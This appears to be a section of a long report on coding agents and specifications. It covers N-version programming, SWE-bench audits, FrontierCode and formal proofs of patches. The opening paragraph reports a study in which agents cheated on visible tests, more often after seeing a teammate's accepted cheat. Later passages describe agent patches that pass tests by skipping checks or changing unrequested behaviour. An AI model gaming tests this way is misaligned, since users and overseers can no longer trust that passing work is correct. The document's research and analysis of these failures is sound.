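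What an agent sees when it starts work can also affect whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed agents from six frontier models a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again. Vaid did not test codebases, but a coding agent reads existing code before it changes anything, so a shortcut left by an earlier run could plausibly encourage the next one to take another.

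### Tests written after the code

Someone else wrote the tests for all these agents. In everyday use, a developer often has the same agent write a program and then test it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examined how well such tests find faults.

Five small or medium-sized models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for tasks from three benchmarks. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave some wrong results, and for each task chose the one whose fault was hardest to find. The model that wrote it then wrote tests, either in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description. A fault counted as found if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

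Tests written in the continued conversation found about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone found 25%. All five models showed this difference. When a model could see the code, asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not eliminate the difference.

Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained the difference. In many cases, tests written from the description alone reached the faulty behaviour less often than the others, but they still found more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the difference probably comes from the expected results written into the tests. A model that has just written a faulty program tends to use the program's output as the expected result.

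These percentages apply only to incorrect programs whose faults were chosen for being hard to find. A strong model will write fewer incorrect programs. Starting a new conversation for the tests is an easy improvement, but it still left three quarters of these faults undetected.

For repeatability, the consequences are worse than a missed fault. Suppose that in one run the agent writes program C, which rounds, and tests it on the 5-cent item with SAVE10. That test may well check for a whole number of cents. In another run the agent writes program A and a test that checks for 4.5 cents. Both programs pass their own tests, so the tests don't make the two runs' programs behave more alike. If the team then keeps the tests from whichever run came first, they become regression tests, and every later patch has to preserve a rounding decision that nobody at the shop made.

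## Forty-eight programs written from one specification

If a specification worked like source code, different agents that received it would write programs with the same behaviour. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) is the closest published test of this. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, whereas the repeated-sampling experiments gave one model the same task many times. They then ran the resulting programs on a million inputs. The study repeated a 1986 experiment in which the programmers were students.

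### The experiment of 1986

In N-version programming, several people independently write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works if the versions fail on different inputs. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, independently of one another, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Engineers who use the method therefore want programs that differ, at least in their mistakes. Spec-driven developers want the programs to be the same, so both groups need to know how alike programs written from one specification are.

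In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It returns 241 true-or-false results, and a run counted as a failure if any result differed from that of a trusted reference program. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students also received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same mistake from all of them.

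To see whether the programs failed independently, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i fails. With independent failures,

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the probability that no program fails, the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. For the 1986 programs, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this predicts 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255.

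Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to a UCLA experiment that had found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 64-page UCLA specification had prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, so the six programs had practically identical designs. They meant this as a criticism, but a spec-driven developer would welcome it, since a structural specification had apparently produced much the same design in six programming languages.

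### The same specification, forty years later

Ron and colleagues kept the 1986 specification word for word. As in 1986, they also supplied examples, 15 in this case, and a ready-made function for comparing numbers. They did not provide an algorithm or a code skeleton. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave a wrong result in the 200 acceptance tests. Agents could not repair a rejected program, although they could in normal use. Ron and colleagues ran the other 48 programs on the million inputs.

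| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a three-program vote | about 40 | 131 |

Much of this supports the case for specifications. The average program was right on 99.96% of the inputs, and 27 programs, written by different agents in three languages, agreed on all 241 results for each of the million inputs. Those 27 included all 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex.

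The other 21 programs often failed on the same inputs. Of their 210 possible pairs, 121 had exactly the same failures, and 87 of those pairs were programs from different agents. The published totals fit exactly if 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, some of them on others too, and another two programs shared ten further failures. Two programs that each failed on 419 random inputs would usually have had no failures in common. In 1986, no more than eight programs had failed on any one input.

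### Two causes of shared failures

Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they don't.

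Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this error came from a wrong idea about geometry that the agents shared. The specified condition is that the points can be contained "within or on a circle" of the given radius, which is clear enough.

A rarer error, involving angles, was the specification's fault. One condition holds if three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is a parameter. The glossary allows the angle to be measured in either direction, giving θ or 2π − θ. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, but the specification requires programs to compare numbers to only six significant digits. If ε is 3, the limits are 0.141593 and 6.14159. An angle of 0.141591 is below the lower limit, so the condition holds. Measured in the other direction, the same angle is 6.141594, which equals the upper limit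 to six digits, so the condition fails.

Knight and Leveson had introduced the comparison function because rounding had caused spurious disagreements between programs in the earlier experiment, but the function created another source of variation. Four of the 1986 programs had a related problem because they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' grasp of numerical analysis and did not think ambiguity in the specification had caused any of the shared faults. However, the glossary's statement about angles was wrong, even though two groups of researchers had already used and revised the specification.

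It isn't always clear whether to blame the specification or the program. Another condition depends on how far points lie from "the line joining the first and last" of a group. At least one program measured the distance to the segment between those two points, while the reference program used the infinite line through them. Ron and colleagues count this as a coding error, though a reader could take the phrase either way, and the agents never saw the reference program that determined which reading was correct.

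Programs can fail on the same inputs even when they contain different mistakes. In a later analysis of the 1986 programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different errors caused correlated failures, because some inputs are difficult for several parts of the solution.

### What 200 random tests can show

All 48 programs had passed 200 random tests. A program that fails on a share p of inputs passes n such tests with probability

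(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a program with 419 failures in a million, p is 0.000419, and the chance of passing 200 tests is about 92%. Even the worst program, which failed on about 1% of inputs, had a 12% chance of passing. The acceptance test was therefore unlikely to catch the circle mistake. Catching it in any one program with 95% probability would take about 7,150 random tests, although a tester who suspected the mistake could check for it with a single test that had three points almost in a line.

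Whether 419 failures in a million matter depends on how the program is used. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million unusual radar events correspond to about 20 years of operation. At that rate, a program with the circle mistake would give a wrong result about every two and a half weeks.

A tester needs about three million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million, because (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about three million. The 27 programs that passed a million tests could therefore still fail on up to three inputs in a million.

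Running a small program three million times takes little computing power today, but somebody has to know the right answer for each run. Ron and colleagues had a reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests of its own. A team writing a new specification has no such program. If it did, it wouldn't need an agent to write one. A team regenerating an existing program can use the old version as a reference for behavior that should stay the same, if the old version was right.

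Life-critical systems would need more testing than anyone could carry out. Aviation engineers interpret the rule for critical systems on airliners as a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and showing that a system meets it would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that combining several versions doesn't solve this problem, because experiments also can't establish that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

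### Agreement is not correctness

A team without a reference program might generate two programs and trust them wherever they agree. On the 419 inputs, both programs are right in 435 of the 1,128 possible pairs, only one is right in 540, and both are wrong in 153. Because each result is either true or false, two wrong programs give the same answer, so about a quarter of the pairs that agree on these inputs (153 of 588) are wrong. Getting the same result on every run would not help a team if its model always used the wrong circle.

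Agreement also doesn't prove that the specification caused it. Ron and colleagues had no group of agents working without the specification, and it is hard to imagine one for their task. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) included such a group in a study of moving database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. On 75 pieces of code, three implementers agreed 83.1% of the time without a specification and 83.8% with an 18-document one. The specification did raise the share of code that loaded without errors from 72.0% to 97.3%. But in separate checks against a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 results were correct with or without it.

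The models in that study were translating the original Oracle code, which already showed most of what the new code had to do, so the result applies less well to programs written from scratch. The measured benefit of the specification also varied between repeated runs by a median of 14.4 percentage points, enough to hide a modest effect. Still, a team that measures agreement between programs only when the models have the specification can't tell how much of that agreement comes from the models' shared tendencies.

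### What a majority vote recovers

Ron and colleagues address these problems by using the differences between the programs. They simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

A vote removes any failure that only one program in the group makes. The worst program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and most of its failures occurred in no other program, so outvoting it lowered the average failure rate considerably. But in 31% of groups of three, two members share the circle mistake, and the group fails on all 419 inputs. Groups of five would still fail this way 27% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million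 instead of 131.

A vote picks the most common answer, which is right only if most programs are right. Here 30 of the 48 programs handled the circles correctly. If 30 had made the mistake instead, adding more programs would have made the vote more certain to pick the wrong answer.

The benefit is also modest on other problems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 competition problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved without an error from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of what the gain would have been if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when the same model wrote all the programs. Changing the programming language or prompt style mattered much less than changing the model. Competition problems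 have precise descriptions with one correct behaviour, so ambiguity can't be the main reason the programs failed together.

### Disagreement as a test of the specification

A team can compare several programs during development instead of running them all in production. SpecFix does this with programs from one model. Shape of Code's *Specification based programming* suggests repeating the comparison each time the specification changes, and *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) suggests also comparing programs from different models. *BeSpec* (2026) describes a tool that runs a pool of programs on the same inputs and records where they disagree or crash. ClarifyGPT checks generated programs for consistency and asks the user targeted questions, according to *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026).

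In the interceptor experiment, five programs picked at random from the 48 would include both right and wrong treatments of the circle 91% of the time. Only 20% of the time would they include at least one of the two programs behind the ten other shared failures, which probably came from the angle problem. Even with one of those two in the sample, it would take about 300,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding a difference that appears on ten inputs in a million. Someone would then have to work out whether one group of programs is wrong or the specification allows both answers, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

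*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) deliberately creates disagreement on choices that every program would otherwise make the same way. It lists points that the description leaves open and, for each, has a model write two programs meant to differ only on that point. When an input makes the two programs give different results, a person chooses the right result, and that decision is recorded. In 40 tasks, the method found such an input for 37 of the 40 open points with each of two models. Later programs followed the recorded decision on that input in all 210 attempts.

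If A and C were the two programs, the shop owner would decide about rounding before an agent wrote the final program. But a person or model must first notice that rounding is an open question.

### One function and one run

Ron and colleagues generated one program per combination, so their results can't show how often the same agent would repeat its mistake. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had three agents rewrite six Python projects three times each. Differences between identical runs accounted for 61% of the variation in how closely the new code resembled the original, while the choice of agent accounted for less than 1%. They compared the code's text rather than its behaviour, but the differences in a table with one run per agent may likewise be due more to chance than to the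 agents.

The interceptor problem is also unusually self-contained. Its specification rules out any effect of one call on the next, the program has no database or files to change, and the comparison covers only the 241 results. An agent that patches a shop's code has to work with carts, stock counts and other people's code. Voting could make matters worse there. If A, B and another correct program take turns computing the total of one shared cart, B returns the right answer but leaves the discounted prices in the cart for the next program. Three versions of `addItem` that all write to the same cart would add the item three times.

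## Audits and proofs of patches that pass every test

The interceptor program had no existing code to break, but coding agents mostly write patches to code that other people rely on. Researchers have studied such patches mainly with SWE-bench. Several groups have since re-examined patches that passed its tests to find out how reliably passing shows that a patch is correct.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

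Each task starts from an issue, a report of a problem that a developer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests that will score it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of these hidden tests: tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and regression tests. A patch has to pass every test in both sets. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair, which it named SWE-bench Verified.

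SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed as part of the fix, so its regression tests cover less than a project's full suite. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's test files on passing patches from three agents, and on average 7.8% of the patches failed. A team can avoid this gap by running its whole suite. But the failures were in test files that the developer had no reason to change for the fix, which suggests that some of these patches had effects well away from the code that the issue concerned.

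### Patches that behave differently from the developer's

To look for differences that no existing test shows, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. It takes two versions of a project, one with the agent's patch and one with the developer's, and works in three steps:

1. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of function calls from each test to the patched code.
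2. From these chains it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly. Each of them either contains patched code or calls it, sometimes through other functions.
3. For each function, a language model reads both patches and writes tests meant to pass on one version and fail on the other.

PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. In 36 of them, the agent's approach was similar to the developer's but differed in the details. In another 21, the agent's patch changed more behaviour than the developer's.

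One of the patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic simplification switched off, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 failed with an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The check for imaginary numbers was faulty, and the developer corrected it. The agent's patch instead skipped the check whenever simplification was off. This removed the error and passed the tests, but it also made the library accept points with truly imaginary coordinates, which nobody had asked for. No test covered that case until PatchDiff generated one.

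Of the 77 patches, 22 were certainly wrong. Wang and colleagues combine these with the failures on the full test suites and estimate that the agents' published scores were 6.2 percentage points too high.

The other 55 patches matter more for repeatability than for correctness. They behaved differently from the developer's patch, but Wang and colleagues couldn't be certain they were wrong, often because the issue allowed more than one answer. The developer and the agent had implemented the same request differently, and the same tests accepted both versions. The true share of patches that behave differently may well be higher than 29.6%, since PatchDiff could report only the differences for which GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, managed to write a test. All three agents tested are now old.

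### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, judge a patch on more than how the code behaves. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models. Most of these had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and were included to check whether the tests rejected good patches, which they rarely did. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

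The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR adjusted the models' results to account for this strictness. After the adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests still would not have been merged, and the models' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

Reviewers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches didn't solve the problem, or solved it but broke other code. The reviewers couldn't run tests, and the agents couldn't revise their patches after a review, as a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a lasting limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

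These maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted. A team that relies on review to catch what its tests miss will get some variation from the reviewers as well as from the model.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Hidden tests can also reject correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. These flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the whole collection, and the audit did not cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

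In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one issue was a request to make a tool that draws diagrams of Python code take account of type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer had happened to create. An agent that solved the problem without a function of that name failed because the tests couldn't start.

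In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not mention. In one case, a developer had fixed three separate problems in a single patch and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.

In both cases, the issue and the tests are in effect two specifications that disagree. A developer who lets the agent read the tests mostly avoids the naming problem, because the agent can see what to call its function. But the tests then determine part of the program's structure, perhaps without anyone intending it.

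OpenAI's other reason was that the answers had been in the models' training data. All the leading models it tested could reproduce the developer's fix, or exact wording from the issue, for at least some tasks. In one task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A model that has memorized a fix may well produce it on every run, even if the specification is vague. High agreement between runs on well-known public code is therefore weak evidence about what the same model would do with a company's private code.

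OpenAI at first recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

### Grading a patch as a maintainer would

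FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Cognition sells a coding agent of its own. According to Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The grading combines several methods:

- hidden tests check the requested behaviour, and a language model can adapt them to the names that the agent chose;
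- commands run the project's existing checks for regressions and formatting;
- the agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they test something;
- scope checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change, and in some tasks a model also judges whether the edit stays in the right part of a file;
- a language model reviews the code against criteria that the maintainer has written.

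The maintainer marks some of these criteria as essential, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero.

The scope checks resemble a frame condition, but they apply to the code's text, not its behavior. They would reject a patch to `total` that also rewrote the stock module, but accept program B, which changes the cart from inside the function the agent was supposed to write.

One of the tasks shows why correct behaviour alone may not satisfy a maintainer. The agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and send every warning in a C++ program through it. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The function currently writes to standard error too, so no test of the program's current output can detect the difference. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write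 to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go to the file, and the rest will still go to standard error.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more essential criteria. Some of them check that when an issue reports a bug in one part of the code, the agent also fixes the same bug in a related part. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one that the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding rare cases that the merged version handled wrongly. The developer's patch can therefore be the wrong one, which is a weakness of methods like PatchDiff that compare an agent's patch with it.

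When FrontierCode launched in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This is weak evidence against specifications, because FrontierCode deliberately gives agents short descriptions and leaves them to infer the rest. Cognition describes current models as "very good at following extensive, careful problem specs".

### Five hundred issues with proofs

Tests check only selected cases, however long the list of criteria is. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gave each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified a formal specification, which a verifier can check for all the inputs the specification allows. The tasks were real issues in large codebases, whereas earlier work on verified code from models had mostly used small, self-contained exercises and supplied the specification.

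In one of them, Matplotlib, a plotting library, cuts off part of a histogram because it calculates the plot's boundaries from a simplified outline. Let V be the full set of points in the outline, and let the result be four numbers: xmin, xmax, ymin and ymax. The specification requires that

for every point (x, y) in V: xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax,

and that each of the four numbers is a coordinate of at least one point in V. The first condition makes the box large enough and the second makes it no larger than necessary. Only one box satisfies both, so any two programs that meet this specification return the same four numbers for the same points. It takes a few lines to state, and it leaves the method of calculation entirely open.

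Language models wrote the specifications with access to the developer's fix and the hidden tests. For each specification, a machine-checked proof had to show that a program equivalent to the developer's fix satisfied it, and a program with the original bug had to fail it. Other models tested the specification by writing incorrect programs that it should reject and unusual but correct ones that it should accept. In the end, the specifications correctly classified all of the more than 16,000 programs in this collection.

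Ma, Mikek and colleagues did this separately in three formal languages. Nagini adds contracts to ordinary Python, Velvet is a small programming language with automatic proofs, and Lean is a proof assistant in which the model has to write the proof itself. As a control, they also wrote each specification in structured English, with sentences of the form "when this happens, the system shall do that". Without it, a gain from a formal specification might only have meant that agents benefit from a good description.

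### What the specifications changed

The agent in the experiment was Claude Opus 4.8, which led FrontierCode when it first appeared in June 2026. Stronger models have come out since. The ranges in the table cover the three formal languages.

| What the agent worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
| The issue and a formal specification it wrote itself | 83.8% to 85.6% | 84.0% to 85.4% (proof) |
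| The issue and a prose specification it wrote itself | 84.2% | 57.2% (audit) |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% | 93.6% to 95.0% (proof) |
| A correct prose specification | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |

In the audit, another model tried to write a test that failed on the agent's patch and passed on the developer's. If it succeeded, the agent's patch no longer counted as a pass. For agents given only the issue, the audit rejected 134 of the 425 patches that had passed, or about 32%. This lowered the pass rate across all 500 tasks by 26.8 percentage points, which Ma, Mikek and colleagues mistakenly describe as 26.8% of the passing patches.

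The 32% is close to the 29.6% that PatchDiff found with much weaker agents, though the newer auditor was probably also better at finding differences. Ma, Mikek and colleagues treat every such difference as evidence of a wrong patch. Wang and colleagues, who checked by hand, were certain of an error in only 29% of the cases they examined. If the same rate held here, about 9% of the passing patches would definitely be wrong, and most of the other patches that differed would involve issues that allowed more than one behaviour. The full 32% is the relevant figure for a team that wants to regenerate its code, because a caller can depend on either behaviour.

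Giving the agent a correct formal specification raised the share of tasks it solved from 85% to about 95%. Part of this gain came from showing the agent where to change the code, since a specification names the functions involved. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues told the agent only which functions and files to change, it solved 88.2% of tasks. The remaining gain of about seven points came from telling the agent more exactly what the code should do.

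Some of that extra knowledge wasn't in the issue. In one scikit-learn task, the issue suggests capping a threshold at 1, but the developer's fix sets it to infinity and the hidden test checks for infinity. The formal specification had to mention infinity, so an agent that received it could pass a test that anyone following the issue would fail. Ma, Mikek and colleagues recorded 11 to 37 tasks, depending on the language, in which the specification had to reveal more than the issue did. Agents solved 45 to 56 more tasks with the supplied specifications, so these cases can't account for the whole gain. But the experiment measures the value of a specification whose author already knew the answer, as with the skeletons that Golatkar and colleagues took from finished programs.

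### Is prose good enough?

The structured English led to more passing patches than any of the formal languages, perhaps partly because it covered more. The English specifications routinely required unrelated behaviour to stay the same, and the formal ones often left this out. Prose can state that requirement in one sentence, but in a formal language the writer has to model the unrelated behaviour first.

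Ma, Mikek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct, because the audit cut the prose result from 97.8% to 80.0%, while patches written from formal specifications rarely failed their proofs. This comparison isn't quite fair to prose, because the two groups of patches were held to different standards. Patches written from prose had to match the developer's patch on every input the auditor could think of. Patches written from formal specifications only had to satisfy the specification, which may leave some behaviour open, and the main results don't show how many would have survived the same audit. A proof is the stronger check of what the specification covers, because it rules out every counterexample instead of searching for one, but an audit can also find differences in behaviour outside the specification.

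The prose result also looks better when compared with having no specification. Without one, 58.2% of the tasks ended with a patch that the auditor could not distinguish from the developer's. With correct prose, 80.0% did, so prose removed about half of the shortfall. Of all the figures in the study, this one bears most directly on the claim that a good written specification makes the result predictable. Even with correct prose, the auditor could still show a difference from the developer's patch in about 18% of the passing patches.

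### When the agent writes the specification

Most developers will not have a specification derived from a correct fix. They may ask the agent to write one, as several spec-driven tools do. In the experiment, the agent usually managed to prove its code correct against its own specification, but it solved about as many issues as it did without one.

To find out why, Ma, Mikek and colleagues had the model write specifications from the issue and the code alone, then audited them. In Nagini, 46% of the specifications passed the audit, compared with 60% in Velvet and 61% in Lean. The most common fault was covering too little of what the issue required, which affected 42.5% of the specifications on average. They were rarely wrong about the functions they described, and seldom ruled out legitimate inputs or accepted a program with the original bug.

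Suppose a shop accepts discount codes on its website and in its phone app, and a customer reports that it rejects a code typed in lower case. The agent writes a correct specification for the website's function, fixes that function and proves that it meets the specification. The proof is valid, but the app still rejects the code, and the verifier cannot detect this because it checks only the website's function.

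The agent's specifications failed the audit in 92% of the tasks where its patch failed the hidden tests, and in 51% of the tasks where its patch passed. So in about half of the tasks that looked solved, the agent's specification did not precisely define the required behaviour.

*SWE-Proof* also reports a more encouraging result. When the agent was told which functions and files to change and then wrote its own formal specification, between 89.6% and 92.0% of its patches passed both the tests and the proof. With the same hint but no specification, 88.2% passed the tests alone. The difference is small, but it fits the diagnosis and suggests that writing a specification may help when a person or another tool has already worked out which code needs to change.

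### What the proofs take for granted

*SWE-Proof* guarantees that a Python patch solves the task if the patch is equivalent to another program and that program satisfies the specification, given certain assumptions about the code it calls. Each condition needs support from outside the proof.

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what the people who filed the issue wanted. Even correct specifications of the same fix can differ. One Django task concerns an object that keeps its identifier in memory after the program deletes it from the database. The fix is a single line. The Nagini specification requires, among other things, that the code issue exactly one deletion command and leave the object unchanged if the database refuses the deletion. The Velvet specification requires only that the identifier be cleared and that the function report the number of deleted rows it was given. The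 prose version also requires that clearing the identifier not cause another database query. Ma, Mikek and colleagues accepted all of these, although a program can satisfy one without satisfying another. A team that regenerated this code from the Velvet version would have no guarantee about how often the code contacted the database.

The assumptions about existing code are called axioms. Proving every function that a patch calls, and every function that those call in turn, would take far too long, so the proof assumes a short statement about each. In the Matplotlib task, the new code calls an existing function with simplification turned off, and the axiom is that this function then returns all the points, in order. If that were false for some outline, the proof would establish nothing about the plot. Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested their axioms by calling the real functions 25.7 million times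 and found no violation in any task they accepted. Of the 500 tasks, 350 had no axioms in any of the languages.

Another gap is that the verifier checks different code from the code the project runs. A Lean program has to correspond to a Python patch, but no proof shows that it does. When Claude worked from a supplied specification, three models audited whether its verified program matched its patch, and a majority judged them equivalent in 99.3% of cases. For the reference programs, Ma, Mikek and colleagues also ran the modelled and real versions on at least 100,000 inputs per task where possible. This required translating Velvet and Lean programs into Python, which the researchers regard as the weakest part of the guarantee.

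All of this is careful but finite testing. It moves the uncertainty from the patch to its surroundings and to the translation, and leaves far fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. But a reader who hears that a patch comes with a machine-checked proof could easily expect a stronger guarantee.

### Changes that the specifications could not see

Ma, Mikek and colleagues also tried their method on the 266 Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, where patches are about ten times as long. It worked in all three formal languages for 242 tasks, failed in only some of the languages for two, and failed in all three for 22. Those 22 failed because preconditions and postconditions describe a function's input and output values, and in these tasks the old and new code compute the same values, so a specification that accepted the new version would also have accepted the old one.

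| What the patch changed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Names, or where in the project the code is | 16 |
| The arguments that a function takes | 2 |
| Internal data structures | 2 |
| Effects outside the computed values, such as on processes or files | 2 |

One patch, for example, renamed six commands in a web browser, and another replaced a Python list with a tuple, which is similar but can't be modified. Ma, Mikek and colleagues attribute the limit to these tasks, not to the specification languages. They are right in a sense, since it would be odd to ask for a proof that somebody has moved a function to another file.

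An agent can also make such changes when nobody has requested them. Suppose an agent corrects `total` and renames a helper function that the invoice page also uses. Every value the verifier checks is correct, so the proof succeeds, but the invoice page stops working because it calls a function that no longer exists. An ordinary regression test that opens the page would catch this, so for this kind of change it can be more useful than a proof.

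### The code that calls the patch

These proofs generally cover the changed functions and the functions they call, but not the changed functions' callers. Occasionally the model does include a caller, mostly in Lean, which has no direct way to describe changes to data in memory. The specification then has to include the function that owns the data.

The limit is clearer in the longer patches of SWE-bench Pro. They change an average of 146 lines, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified, but their Nagini specifications model slightly fewer functions, 1.22 per task instead of 1.41. Much of a long patch is small adjustments to the many places that call the changed code, and the specifications leave out most of these. If a patch made `total` return cents and corrected every page that displays the result, the proof would probably cover `total` and none of the pages.

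Proofs can protect callers under certain conditions. Suppose each caller has a proof of its own that relies only on the contract of the function it calls. If the function gets a new contract, those proofs remain valid as long as

pre_old implies pre_new, and pre_old together with post_new implies post_old,

where pre and post are the old and new preconditions and postconditions. The new function has to accept everything that the old one accepted, and promise at least as much about the result. No caller needs a second look.

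Repairing a bug in an existing codebase seldom meets these conditions. The callers usually have no contracts, let alone proofs. A repair is also meant to change behaviour, and *SWE-Proof* accepts a specification only if the old code violates it. Some callers may have adapted to the old code. Suppose `total` omits the discount when the cart holds a single item, so the checkout page takes 10% off in that case. An agent then corrects `total` and proves that it returns the right amount for every cart. A customer who buys one item for 10 now pays 8.10 instead of 9, because both `total` and the checkout page apply the discount.

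Regression tests are the main protection against this. A patch must still pass them to solve a task in *SWE-Proof*, and SWE-bench Verified tasks have a median of 50 regression tests and one test for the fix itself. Some of these regression tests reach the changed code through its callers, but they all come from the files the developer edited. PatchDiff also tests callers, but it gives priority to those closest to the patch and stops after ten functions.

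A team without a developer's fix to compare against could adapt the same idea by running the code before and after the agent's patch on the same inputs, through the functions that call it. Somebody would then have to decide whether the issue had asked for each difference. In the shop, the checkout page would charge 9 for a single-item cart before the patch and 8.10 after it.

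## Measurements of changes that nobody asked for

A patch can fix an issue and also contain unrequested edits. Suppose the shop owner asks for `total` to accept discount codes typed in lower case. One block of the agent's patch does this, and another makes the function ignore spaces around a discount code. All the tests pass, but the shop now accepts discount codes that it used to reject. The owner might welcome this change or never find out about it.

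### Reverting a patch one block at a time

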